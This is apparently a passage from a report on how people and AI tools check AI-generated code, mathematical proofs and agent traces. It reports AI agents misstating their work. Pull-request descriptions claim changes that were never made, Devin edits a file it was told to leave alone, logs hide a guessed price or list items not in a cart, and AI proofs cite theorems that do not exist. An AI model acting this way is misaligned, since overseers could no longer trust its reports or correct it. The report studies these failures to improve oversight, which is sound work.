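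A description of a code change can omit something the AI system did or claim something it didn't do. Omissions are fairly easy to catch because the diff shows the unexpected change. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a pull request in which the agent Devin edited a file it should have left alone. The reviewer told it not to touch the file, saw that the next version still changed it, and asked again before merging. False claims are harder to catch because the reviewer has to look for each promised change and notice that one is missing.

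Reviewers seem to notice some mismatches between descriptions and code. Duma and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues, which found that agents' pull requests with inaccurate descriptions were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge. This finding doesn't show how many mismatches reviewers missed, and the pull requests with inaccurate descriptions may also have had worse code.

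*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system Meta built to automate the comparison. One AI model reads the developer's conversation with the coding agent and related documents to work out what the developer wanted, without seeing the code. Another summarizes the diff without seeing the description. A third compares the two accounts and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how far the code has drifted from the request. Separating the first two steps matters because a model that had read the description might repeat its claims when summarizing the code.

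In a test on 118 diffs, ARCTIC chose the same category as human raters, out of five, 64.4% of the time, and most of its mistakes were off by one category. Maddila and colleagues also compared successive versions of 193 diffs and found that diff authors who saw the score reduced drift by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. However, the evidence for a difference was borderline, and those who saw the score had chosen to use the new interface. A low score would not rule out the payment bug, because an accurate summary of the changed line would still match the request.

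*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they were more willing to review AI-written pull requests that had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project and evidence of testing beyond the routine automatic checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. Rahman and colleagues point out that a correct change can still be hard to review without these things, because the reviewer has to do the explaining and testing that its author skipped.

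### Changes too large to read

Some AI-written changes are too large for anyone to read in full. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude completed the move in 11 days. The original code was about 535,000 lines long. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,780 hours, or nearly 45 working weeks, to read that much code. Reading it in 11 days would take about 20 people working eight hours a day.

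A rewrite like this should do exactly what the old program did, so the old program serves as a specification. Engineers can run the same tests on both and investigate every difference, which takes far less reading. They can't check the change to the payment program this way, because it is supposed to alter what the program does.

Tests catch only the errors they trigger. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real programming problems, each with tests for judging an AI system's solution. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a stronger set of tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%) of the 14,446 solutions that had passed those tests.

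Shen and colleagues used such cases to see whether AI reviewers could catch what the original tests missed. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 55 wrong solutions and 35 correct ones at three levels of effort. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but they accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong solutions and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

The largest model, Opus, did best at high effort, detecting 54.5% of wrong solutions with a false alarm rate of 5.7%. Its d' of 1.69 means it could tell wrong code from correct code, and its c of 0.73 means it leaned towards approving. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers of restaurant recommendations leaned towards rejecting, but they could always see the evidence against a bad choice, whereas a code reviewer has to find it. If 16.7% of incoming solutions were wrong, 8.8% of those Opus accepted at high effort would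 be wrong.

The stronger tests may be too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong solutions, the original problem description may not require the behavior that the failing test checks, so accepting some of those solutions could have been reasonable. As with unwritten conventions, a reviewer can't enforce a requirement that appears only in tests it doesn't see.

An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. In Zietsman's fuel example, Gemini found the error that Claude and Codex missed, which suggests a reviewer from another company can help. But all four tools missed the rule about diagnosis codes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes inserting known defects into realistic pull requests to measure how much a different model adds.

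Programmers adopt few of the code changes that AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. According to Duma and colleagues, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) analyzed over 22,000 AI review comments and found that those with concrete code suggestions were significantly more likely to lead to changes. Ignored comments may still have been right. The topics AI reviewers comment on offer a partial explanation for the low adoption rate. At Meta, 30.8% of AI comments were about best practices and standards and 2.0% were about security, compared with 7.2% and 19.1% of human comments that had led to changes.

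AI can also point reviewers to the parts of a large diff that most need human attention. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 79% had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 25% had used it to prioritize changes within one. ARCTIC's Spotlight feature ranks places in the diff by how serious a problem there might be and gives a reason for each.

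Maddila and colleagues tested Spotlight on 208 diffs in which human reviewers had found at least one real problem. At least one of Spotlight's top five highlighted places matched a known problem in 9.8% of the diffs, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. A person who read only the highlighted places would still have missed every known problem in about nine out of ten diffs.

Meta nevertheless lets some authors use ARCTIC to approve their own changes without a colleague reviewing them first. Maddila and colleagues report no defects attributed to these changes, but engineers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Teams opted in and only some changes qualified, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. A more cautious design would show the highest-ranked files first but keep the rest of the diff in view, so that a wrong ranking would waste some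 of the reviewer's attention instead of hiding the bug.

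## Proofs: from written arguments to machine-checked ones

A test of the payment program covers only the invoices that somebody thought to try. A mathematical proof covers every case, and the theorem states exactly what the proof has to establish. But somebody still has to check the proof. A reader checks a written proof by working through the argument. A certificate reduces the checking to a short calculation, and a formal proof leaves most of it to a computer.

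### Supplying the missing reasons

Consider the theorem that if the square of a positive integer n is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Here is a student's argument for it, slightly tidied:

> Let n be a positive integer such that n² is a multiple of 3. Then n = 3m, where m is a positive integer. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²), which is a multiple of 3.

Every line is true and the algebra is correct. But the second sentence assumes that n is a multiple of 3, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The rest shows only the converse of the theorem, that n² is a multiple of 3 whenever n is.

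A reader who checks only whether each line is true will miss this. *Scaffold Write Debug* (2026), summarizing research by Alcock and Weber, points out that each step must also follow from the earlier ones. Written proofs omit many of the reasons because including them all would make the proofs impractically long. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, by Inglis and Alcock, describes how readers fill the gaps. At each step, they have to notice whether a reason is needed, work out which one the author had in mind, and judge whether it is valid. A careful reader looks for a reason for "Then n = 3m" and finds none except the theorem itself.

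In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) showed this argument and three others to eight American undergraduates who were learning to write proofs. The table shows how many of the eight judged each argument correctly at first and at the end of an interview lasting about an hour.

| Argument | Correct at first | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 5 | 8 |
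| Many errors | 4 | 5 |
| Key step missing | 4 | 6 |
| Proves the converse | 2 | 7 |

The eight students made 24 judgments of faulty arguments between them. At first they rejected 10, accepted 8 and were unsure about 6. By the end they had rejected 18, a detection rate of 75%, with no false alarms. The interviewer, who taught their course, asked questions that kept them thinking but never told them whether an argument was a proof. The final scores were also higher because students could no longer answer "unsure". Even so, the students could apparently find many of the errors once something made them look again.

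The students mostly checked details such as notation and algebra, and rarely asked what the whole argument established. One student liked the proof of the converse and could "see it better than the rest".

Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 18 undergraduates and 12 mathematicians as they judged six short proofs. One nine-line proof depended on the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected this proof, but only 55% of the students did.

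Mathematicians and students didn't differ significantly in how long they took, but mathematicians moved their eyes between lines more often, 79 times per proof on average compared with 53 for students. Most of the extra movements were between neighboring lines. In the nine-line proof, mathematicians went back and forth more at steps that needed an unstated reason. Students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas.

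### Why mathematicians disagree

Experts catch clear errors well, but they don't always agree on whether a proof is valid. In Inglis and Alcock's study, five of the 12 mathematicians rejected the valid proof from Selden and Selden's set, and the group split six to six on another proof. One mathematician thought the second proof was probably valid but worried about how many assumptions it left unstated. Weber (2008) had found that eight mathematicians all agreed on only two of Selden and Selden's four arguments.

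*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found that 109 mathematicians disagreed substantially about a single calculus proof, and that those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. But *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found strong agreement among 94 mathematicians about typical proofs, with disagreement about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer.

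Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, so they seem to have differed less in their ability to spot errors than in how much they would let an author leave out. That tolerance can depend on who the author is. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently when the researchers changed the supposed author. This is partly reasonable, because a gap matters less if the author could easily have filled it.

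Acceptance by experts isn't final either. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses published proofs whose flaws mathematicians could repair because the plan was sound, and others that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. Experts also sometimes see flaws that aren't there. Quanta Magazine describes an exchange in which Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, thought he had found a flaw in another mathematician's argument but agreed after several messages that the argument worked.

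### What experts found in AI-written proofs

Readers can't assume that an AI system could fill a gap it has left in a proof. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 proofs, with two or three experts for each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The experts called a mathematical error minor only if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without further review.

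The referees repeatedly found that AI systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some proofs claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", while others cited papers that didn't contain the result. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), a developer of one of the systems gives a partial explanation, which is that on some of the unsolved problems the systems lacked one unexpected idea needed to close the last gap. Such a proof can be nearly complete but omit the part that made the problem difficult.

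Some errors were much easier to find than others. On a geometry problem, one system wrote two inequalities on the first page that a referee could reject by rescaling the shapes. Doubling every length multiplied one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither could hold at every size. On the same problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that would have settled the question almost immediately and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem. A referee only had to open that paper to see that it contained no such theorem.

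ChatGPT's error on a problem about random processes was harder to spot. The model cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it held only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with zero probability. ChatGPT described this as the key point of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error.

William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that people are usually poor at checking whether proofs are formally correct but quite good at detecting potential weaknesses in them. That second skill helps an expert who knows which step ought to be hard. Someone less familiar with the subject may take pages of correct routine detail as a sign that the whole proof is careful.

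*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to list 24 distinct errors in 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. The count excludes one of the four systems, whose proofs each had many errors, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole set.

To find these errors, the experts met for two days of intensive grading, which Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Correct proofs could also be hard to grade. One referee considered a proof technically almost flawless but "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its arguments were tangled and unmotivated.

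For the third batch, in October 2026, the organizers designed the scoring to account for the effort of reading wrong proofs. Scores ran from −1 to 1. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. If every correct proof scored 1 and every wrong one −1, a system would gain on average only by submitting proofs that were more likely right than wrong.

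*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Another system, Siege, declined to answer five problems and solved three, so three of its five proofs were correct. The problems and scoring differed from those in the second batch, so the scores don't measure progress between the two batches.

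### Breaking a proof into numbered steps

Many errors go unnoticed because reasons are missing, so it might help to give each reason its own place on the page, as the "Worked from" column did for the office order. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed such a format in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). The proof's writer numbers each step, gives a reason for it, and divides any step that isn't obvious into smaller ones. Here is the valid proof from Selden and Selden's set, in a similar layout. It shows that if n is not a multiple of 3, then n² isn't either.

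```
1. If n = 3k + 1, n² is not a multiple of 3.
   1.1  n² = 9k² + 6k + 1             square 3k + 1
   1.2  n² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1          from 1.1
   1.3  n² leaves remainder 1         from 1.2
2. If n = 3k + 2, n² is not a multiple of 3.
   2.1  n² = 9k² + 12k + 4            square 3k + 2
   2.2  n² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1      from 2.1
   2.3  n² leaves remainder 1         from 2.2
3. n² is not a multiple of 3.         from 1 and 2, which
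                                      cover every such n
```

A reader can check that steps 1 and 2 imply step 3 before looking at the details of either. The step "n = 3m" in the student's proof of the converse would need an entry in the right-hand column, and the student would have had no valid one.

Lamport's best evidence is a personal story. While preparing a class on a theorem about infinite sets, Lamport expanded a half-page proof from a well-known textbook and had written five pages before realizing that the proof was wrong. About twenty years later, Lamport reread the textbook proof several times without finding the mistake, then found it within minutes of starting to rewrite the proof in numbered steps. Lamport found the mistake while writing both times, so the story is better evidence that structure helps authors than that it helps readers.

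Evidence about readers is weaker. In *Comprehending Leron's Structured Proofs* (2011), Fuller, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues tested a related layout that presents the main ideas before the details. Students who read it were better at recognizing a good summary of the proof but no better at justifying its steps. The experiment didn't test whether students could find errors. Inglis and Alcock suggest replacing symbols with words where possible so that students pay more attention to the logic, but they didn't test this.

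The AI-written proofs show that structure alone is not enough. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was instructed to write careful lemmas (smaller results that build up to the main one) and to give a proof or citation for every intermediate claim. It still cited a theorem that didn't exist, and this false citation fit the required format as well as a true one would have. In one AI-written proof, the technical details were all correct, but a referee considered the description of the strategy misleading and possibly false.

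### Certificates that take one calculation to check

Suppose an AI system reports that 8051 is not prime. A reader could confirm this by dividing 8051 by each prime in turn, and would find a factor at the 23rd prime, 83. If the AI instead reports that 8051 = 83 × 97, the reader needs only one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, meaning extra data that lets someone confirm a claim with a short mechanical check. The reader doesn't need to know how the AI found them or whether it is usually reliable. If it had given 83 × 96, the multiplication would have exposed the mistake.

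Not every claim has such a simple certificate. For example, no pair of factors can show that 8053 is prime. Certificates for prime numbers exist, but they are more complicated.

In July 2026, a certificate settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one point into another. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed.

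The AI model Claude Fable helped find this counterexample in three dimensions, which turns a point (x, y, z) into a point (P, Q, R):

```
P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The reader has to check that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some algebra by hand but is routine for computer algebra software. The reader also has to check that the map sends different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to recover the original point from the result. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), R = 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as claimed, and the other values take only a little longer to check.

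In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao called this "an extremely quick verification". *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its computer check to July 20, the day the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the map.

The certificate doesn't explain why such a map exists. The determinant could have had 1,330 terms, and all except the constant cancel. (Tao gives the number that must vanish as 1,299, but the formula in the post gives 1,329. The slip has no effect on the result, because the reader checks the map and not the commentary.)

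Tao's post therefore rebuilds the example from simpler ideas. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear and a quadratic part, which explains the three points. Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step and confirmed it by calculation.

The certificate was possible because the conjecture was false. A single counterexample disproves a claim about every map, whereas proving the claim would have taken more than any one example. The conjecture remained open in two dimensions.

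### What Lean checks and what people still read

A formal proof is written in a language whose every step a computer program can check. Lean is the most prominent such language in recent AI mathematics. Here is the theorem about multiples of 3 in Lean:

```
theorem three_dvd (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ n ^ 2) : 3 ∣ n :=
  Nat.Prime.dvd_of_dvd_pow Nat.prime_three h
```

The first line is the statement that, for any natural number n, if 3 divides n² (the assumption h), then 3 divides n. The second line is the proof, which applies the theorem, from Lean's mathematical library, that a prime number dividing a power of n also divides n.

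Lean expands the second line into a proof term, a complete record of the logical steps. A small program called the kernel then checks whether that record follows the rules of Lean's logic and reaches the stated conclusion. The library theorem has passed the same check. The kernel checks whatever the AI system and its search tools produce, so their mistakes don't get a false theorem accepted.

The kernel itself could have a bug. Thurston observed that large computer programs always seem to have bugs, even after careful testing, and Granville asks whether anyone can provably verify an automated prover's claims. A small kernel is easier to inspect, and people can also check a result with separate software. The Jacobian counterexample, for instance, has been checked in Lean and in Isabelle, another proof system.

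A formal proof can therefore be thousands of lines long without anyone having to read those lines for errors, though people still have to read the statement it proves.

| What to read | What could be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It isn't the intended claim | `(h : 3 ∣ n) : 3 ∣ n ^ 2`, the converse |
| Assumptions in the statement | Nothing satisfies them | n is above 5 and below 3, so any conclusion follows |
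| Definitions | A familiar symbol has an unusual meaning | For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 |
| Axioms | The proof takes a key claim for granted | An extra axiom that 3 divides n |

The axioms are the easiest to check, because a Lean command lists every axiom a proof depends on. Most proofs use only a few standard ones. The list also shows whether the author used Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step.

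Lean would reject the student's unsupported step "n = 3m". But if an AI system stated the converse instead of the intended theorem, Lean would accept a correct proof of it. To catch that mistake, the reader has to understand one line instead of every step of an argument. That is usually far less work, though in advanced mathematics one line may depend on dozens of definitions. The same problem affects proofs that a program meets its specification.

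### A valid proof of an easier problem

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, produced a valid Lean proof for problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem it solved was much easier than the one that had interested mathematicians.

The problem is whether every large enough integer is a sum of powers of several given whole numbers, or bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, with each power of each base used at most once. Subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals of the results must give at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

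The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. Any base to the power of zero is 1, so if it counts, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 in order are:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

The answer then follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. If a list starts with 1 and no later number exceeds the sum of those before it by more than 1, then every positive integer is a sum of numbers from the list. Here, for instance, the numbers before 16 add up to 26.

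For the general proof, let x be any power in the list after the first. For each base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these bounds over all the bases gives x − 1 times the sum of the reciprocals 1/(d − 1), and this product is at least x − 1. So x exceeds the sum of the earlier numbers by at most 1, as the criterion requires.

If 1 doesn't count, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9 and the argument fails immediately. The problem also needs the bases to have no common factor. If all the bases were even, for example, every sum would be even, and no odd number could be reached.

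Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem is easy to solve with Brown's criterion, but nobody had noticed. The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, which found and formalized a proof within hours.

On November 30, Nguyễn (2025) shared news of the result on the Lean community's forum, in a thread titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied 41 minutes later that before anyone got excited, somebody who knew Erdős's problems needed to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

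Lean had checked the proof correctly, and the proof answered the question as two of the papers printed it. Comparing the Lean statement with those papers would not have revealed the problem, because they also left out the condition. To notice it, a reader had to know the third paper or wonder why a question with such a short answer had stayed open. The harder version was still unsolved at the time.

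### What people still did in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems by an internal version of its model Astra. Finding all ten would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of another OpenAI model, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. After Astra found the solutions, people worked with it to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and Astra then formalized the proofs. Readers therefore had a written version to learn from and a formal version to establish that the proofs were correct.

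Mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős problems, called the results "big news" and ranked them above an earlier AI disproof of one of Erdős's conjectures.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, when it had actually found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Formal versions of those solutions could have passed Lean's check, because the mistake was the claim that the problems were unsolved.

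Formal proofs are becoming a common way to publish AI mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks 68 problems that were open in August 2026, 17 of which people or AI systems had solved by about the end of October. For solutions from its own attempts, Epoch links to the Lean proof and a full transcript of the model's work where available. The Lean proof is enough to establish the result, but the transcript may help a mathematician see where the idea came from.

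When an AI system checks an existing paper, it might find its own proof of a theorem and so hide a mistake in the author's proof. *KAPPA* (2026), which uses AI agents and Lean to check statistics papers, avoids this by following the paper's own argument and recording any step that fails as a gap. It then writes a report for the authors with a verdict on each result, the evidence for that verdict, and a list of outside results that a person still needs to check.

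Lean can't check the report because it is prose, so a separate AI agent compares each statement in the report with the records. In one run, the agent found nine problems in the first draft. The draft had even suggested correcting one of the paper's lemmas in a way that none of the reviews had.

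## Agent plans, logs and final reports

Unlike KAPPA's users, people who use other AI agents usually have to compare the agent's report with its records themselves. An agent may spend an hour searching websites or editing files, and the user often comes back only when it has finished. The user then finds a summary, a final answer and a trace, which is the record the agent shows of its plan, actions, reasoning and sources.

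A full log contains the step that went wrong, but it can be too long for anyone to read. A reviewer who reads a summary instead may miss that step, because a summary has to leave some out.

### One guessed price

Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research, carries out tasks in a web browser. It displays its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people ask the agent how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it.

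One guessed price can reverse an agent's conclusion, even if the agent finds every other price and does the arithmetic correctly. Suppose an adult day ticket costs $35, the two-year-old gets in free, and passes for the family cost $350. The agent guesses that the five-year-old's ticket costs $25. Four visits then cost 4 × (35 + 35 + 25) = $380, so the passes save $30. If the ticket actually costs $15, four visits cost $340, and the passes cost $10 more than day tickets.

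The table gives an example of what each part of the trace could contain.

| Part of the trace | Example | Does it reveal the guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find day prices, find pass prices, compare four visits | No |
| Action list | "Youth price not listed, using $25", as one line among dozens | Yes, if the reader gets to that line |
| Screenshots | A ticket page with no youth price | Only to someone looking for that price |
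| Summary | "Collected ticket prices and compared them with annual passes" | No |
| Final answer | "Annual passes would save you $30" | No |

The agent writes the plan before the problem comes up, so even a careful reader of the plan can't find the guess there.

### Three studies of people checking a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer, compared with five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and one of nine attempts to order a pizza.

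Noticing the problem didn't always help, so ten out of twelve doesn't measure how many errors people missed. Of the six people whose agent estimated the youth price, three noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Other choices also affected the total. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

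People found the log long and repetitive, and many focused on the final result. Reading the log didn't always help. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart when the cart held only two, and the person who read the log believed it.

The second study tested three shorter ways to present a trace. Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged answers from tasks that the agent had already finished. The first design was a flowchart of the main actions in order. The second was a text that explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The third had a checklist of requirements that a correct answer must meet and a list of assumptions that the agent had made. In the aquarium example, one assumption could be that a youth ticket costs $25.

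| Design | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers | Correct answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds | 92% |
| Cited text | 52% | 294 seconds | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds | 100% |

The detection rates come from very few judgments: 9, 12 and 15 out of 23. Each design also had its own tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the flowchart may have had the hardest errors to detect. People went back to the full trace eight times with the requirements list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text, which may help explain why the requirements list was both slower and more accurate.

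For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

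| | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The paper expresses these differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. A value of 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With the new design, people found errors faster (g = −0.65), although the confidence interval includes zero. Their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right (g = 0.85).

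The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new design. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new design only because people rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the ordinary trace.

The change in confidence is more worrying than the lack of improvement in accuracy. With the ordinary trace, people felt less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, so they could have used their doubts to decide what to recheck. With the new design, they felt about equally sure of both. The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers made the lists by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed so in its trace, even if this was false.

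### Why a sensible process can end in a wrong answer

People in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct."

Looking up prices and comparing totals is a reasonable way to answer the aquarium question, but the agent would take the same steps whether it found the youth price or guessed it. A flowchart with a box labeled "find ticket prices" would look the same in both cases. Judging the process can still reveal a missing step. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, a check the task required.

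The requirements list didn't fully prevent this mistake. In the third study, people cited a reasonable process less often, but one participant trusted the results because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a graph of the agent's steps. They asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review finished tasks, such as screening job applicants. In some sessions, people saw the prompt, a progress checklist and the output. In others, they could also open the graph and inspect each step's inputs and outputs. People correctly judged that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

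| Error | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No step saved the nonfiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent took a fictional place in a CV for a real European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

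The graph helped most with the news articles, where the error was a connection to the wrong place, and least with the CV, where every step was in order but one fact was wrong. The guessed aquarium price is an error like the one in the CV, which may be one reason the flowchart did poorly in the Microsoft study. That flowchart also showed only selected actions, and the researchers compared it with other summaries. Wu and colleagues compared their graph with a much simpler overview, the progress checklist. Every task in their study contained an error, so the results don't show whether the graph also caused false alarms.

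Accuracy also varied with how people used the graph. Across both conditions, those who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output judged correctly in 1 of 10. People chose how to check, so those who compared sources may have been better reviewers anyway.

### Approving a plan before the agent starts

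Some agents ask the user to approve a plan before they begin. A plan is short enough to read in full, and correcting it takes less work than undoing a finished task, but people approve most flawed plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and three of its six plans were flawed. Among people who could read the plans but not change them, between 3% and 21% distrusted each flawed plan. Overall, people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, the same rate as if they had trusted all six plans.

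One flawed plan put two currency exchanges into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of the exchanges. The plan looked sensible, and to spot the flaw a reader had to know how the agent would carry it out, which the tutorial had explained.

Other participants could edit the plans, which raised the share of correct results on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing made all three good plans worse on average. For an alarm-setting task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked alone. People who can edit a plan can therefore do harm by changing steps that were already correct, as well as by missing errors.

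Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result either. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time when it ran the original plan unsupervised and 23% of the time when people checked each action.

Asking people questions about a plan might make them read it more critically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, three of which had an error in the AI's plan. Some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who answered only the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and those who only considered changes to a step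 accepted the most.

That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The results also changed when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, with people asked about assumptions then less likely than the control group to judge an output accurately. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that questions about assumptions reduce overreliance. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so how helpful people find a check may be a poor guide to how well it works.

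An agent can also ask for approval before individual actions. Each decision is then smaller, but the reviewer may miss a problem that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested several approval interfaces, with 20 people using each, and found no improvement for violations of this kind. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), users of the open-source agent OpenClaw complained about repeated permission prompts but found it easy to check work before or after a run. One user's only rule was that the agent could send nothing without a person's approval.

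### How often final reports misstate the work

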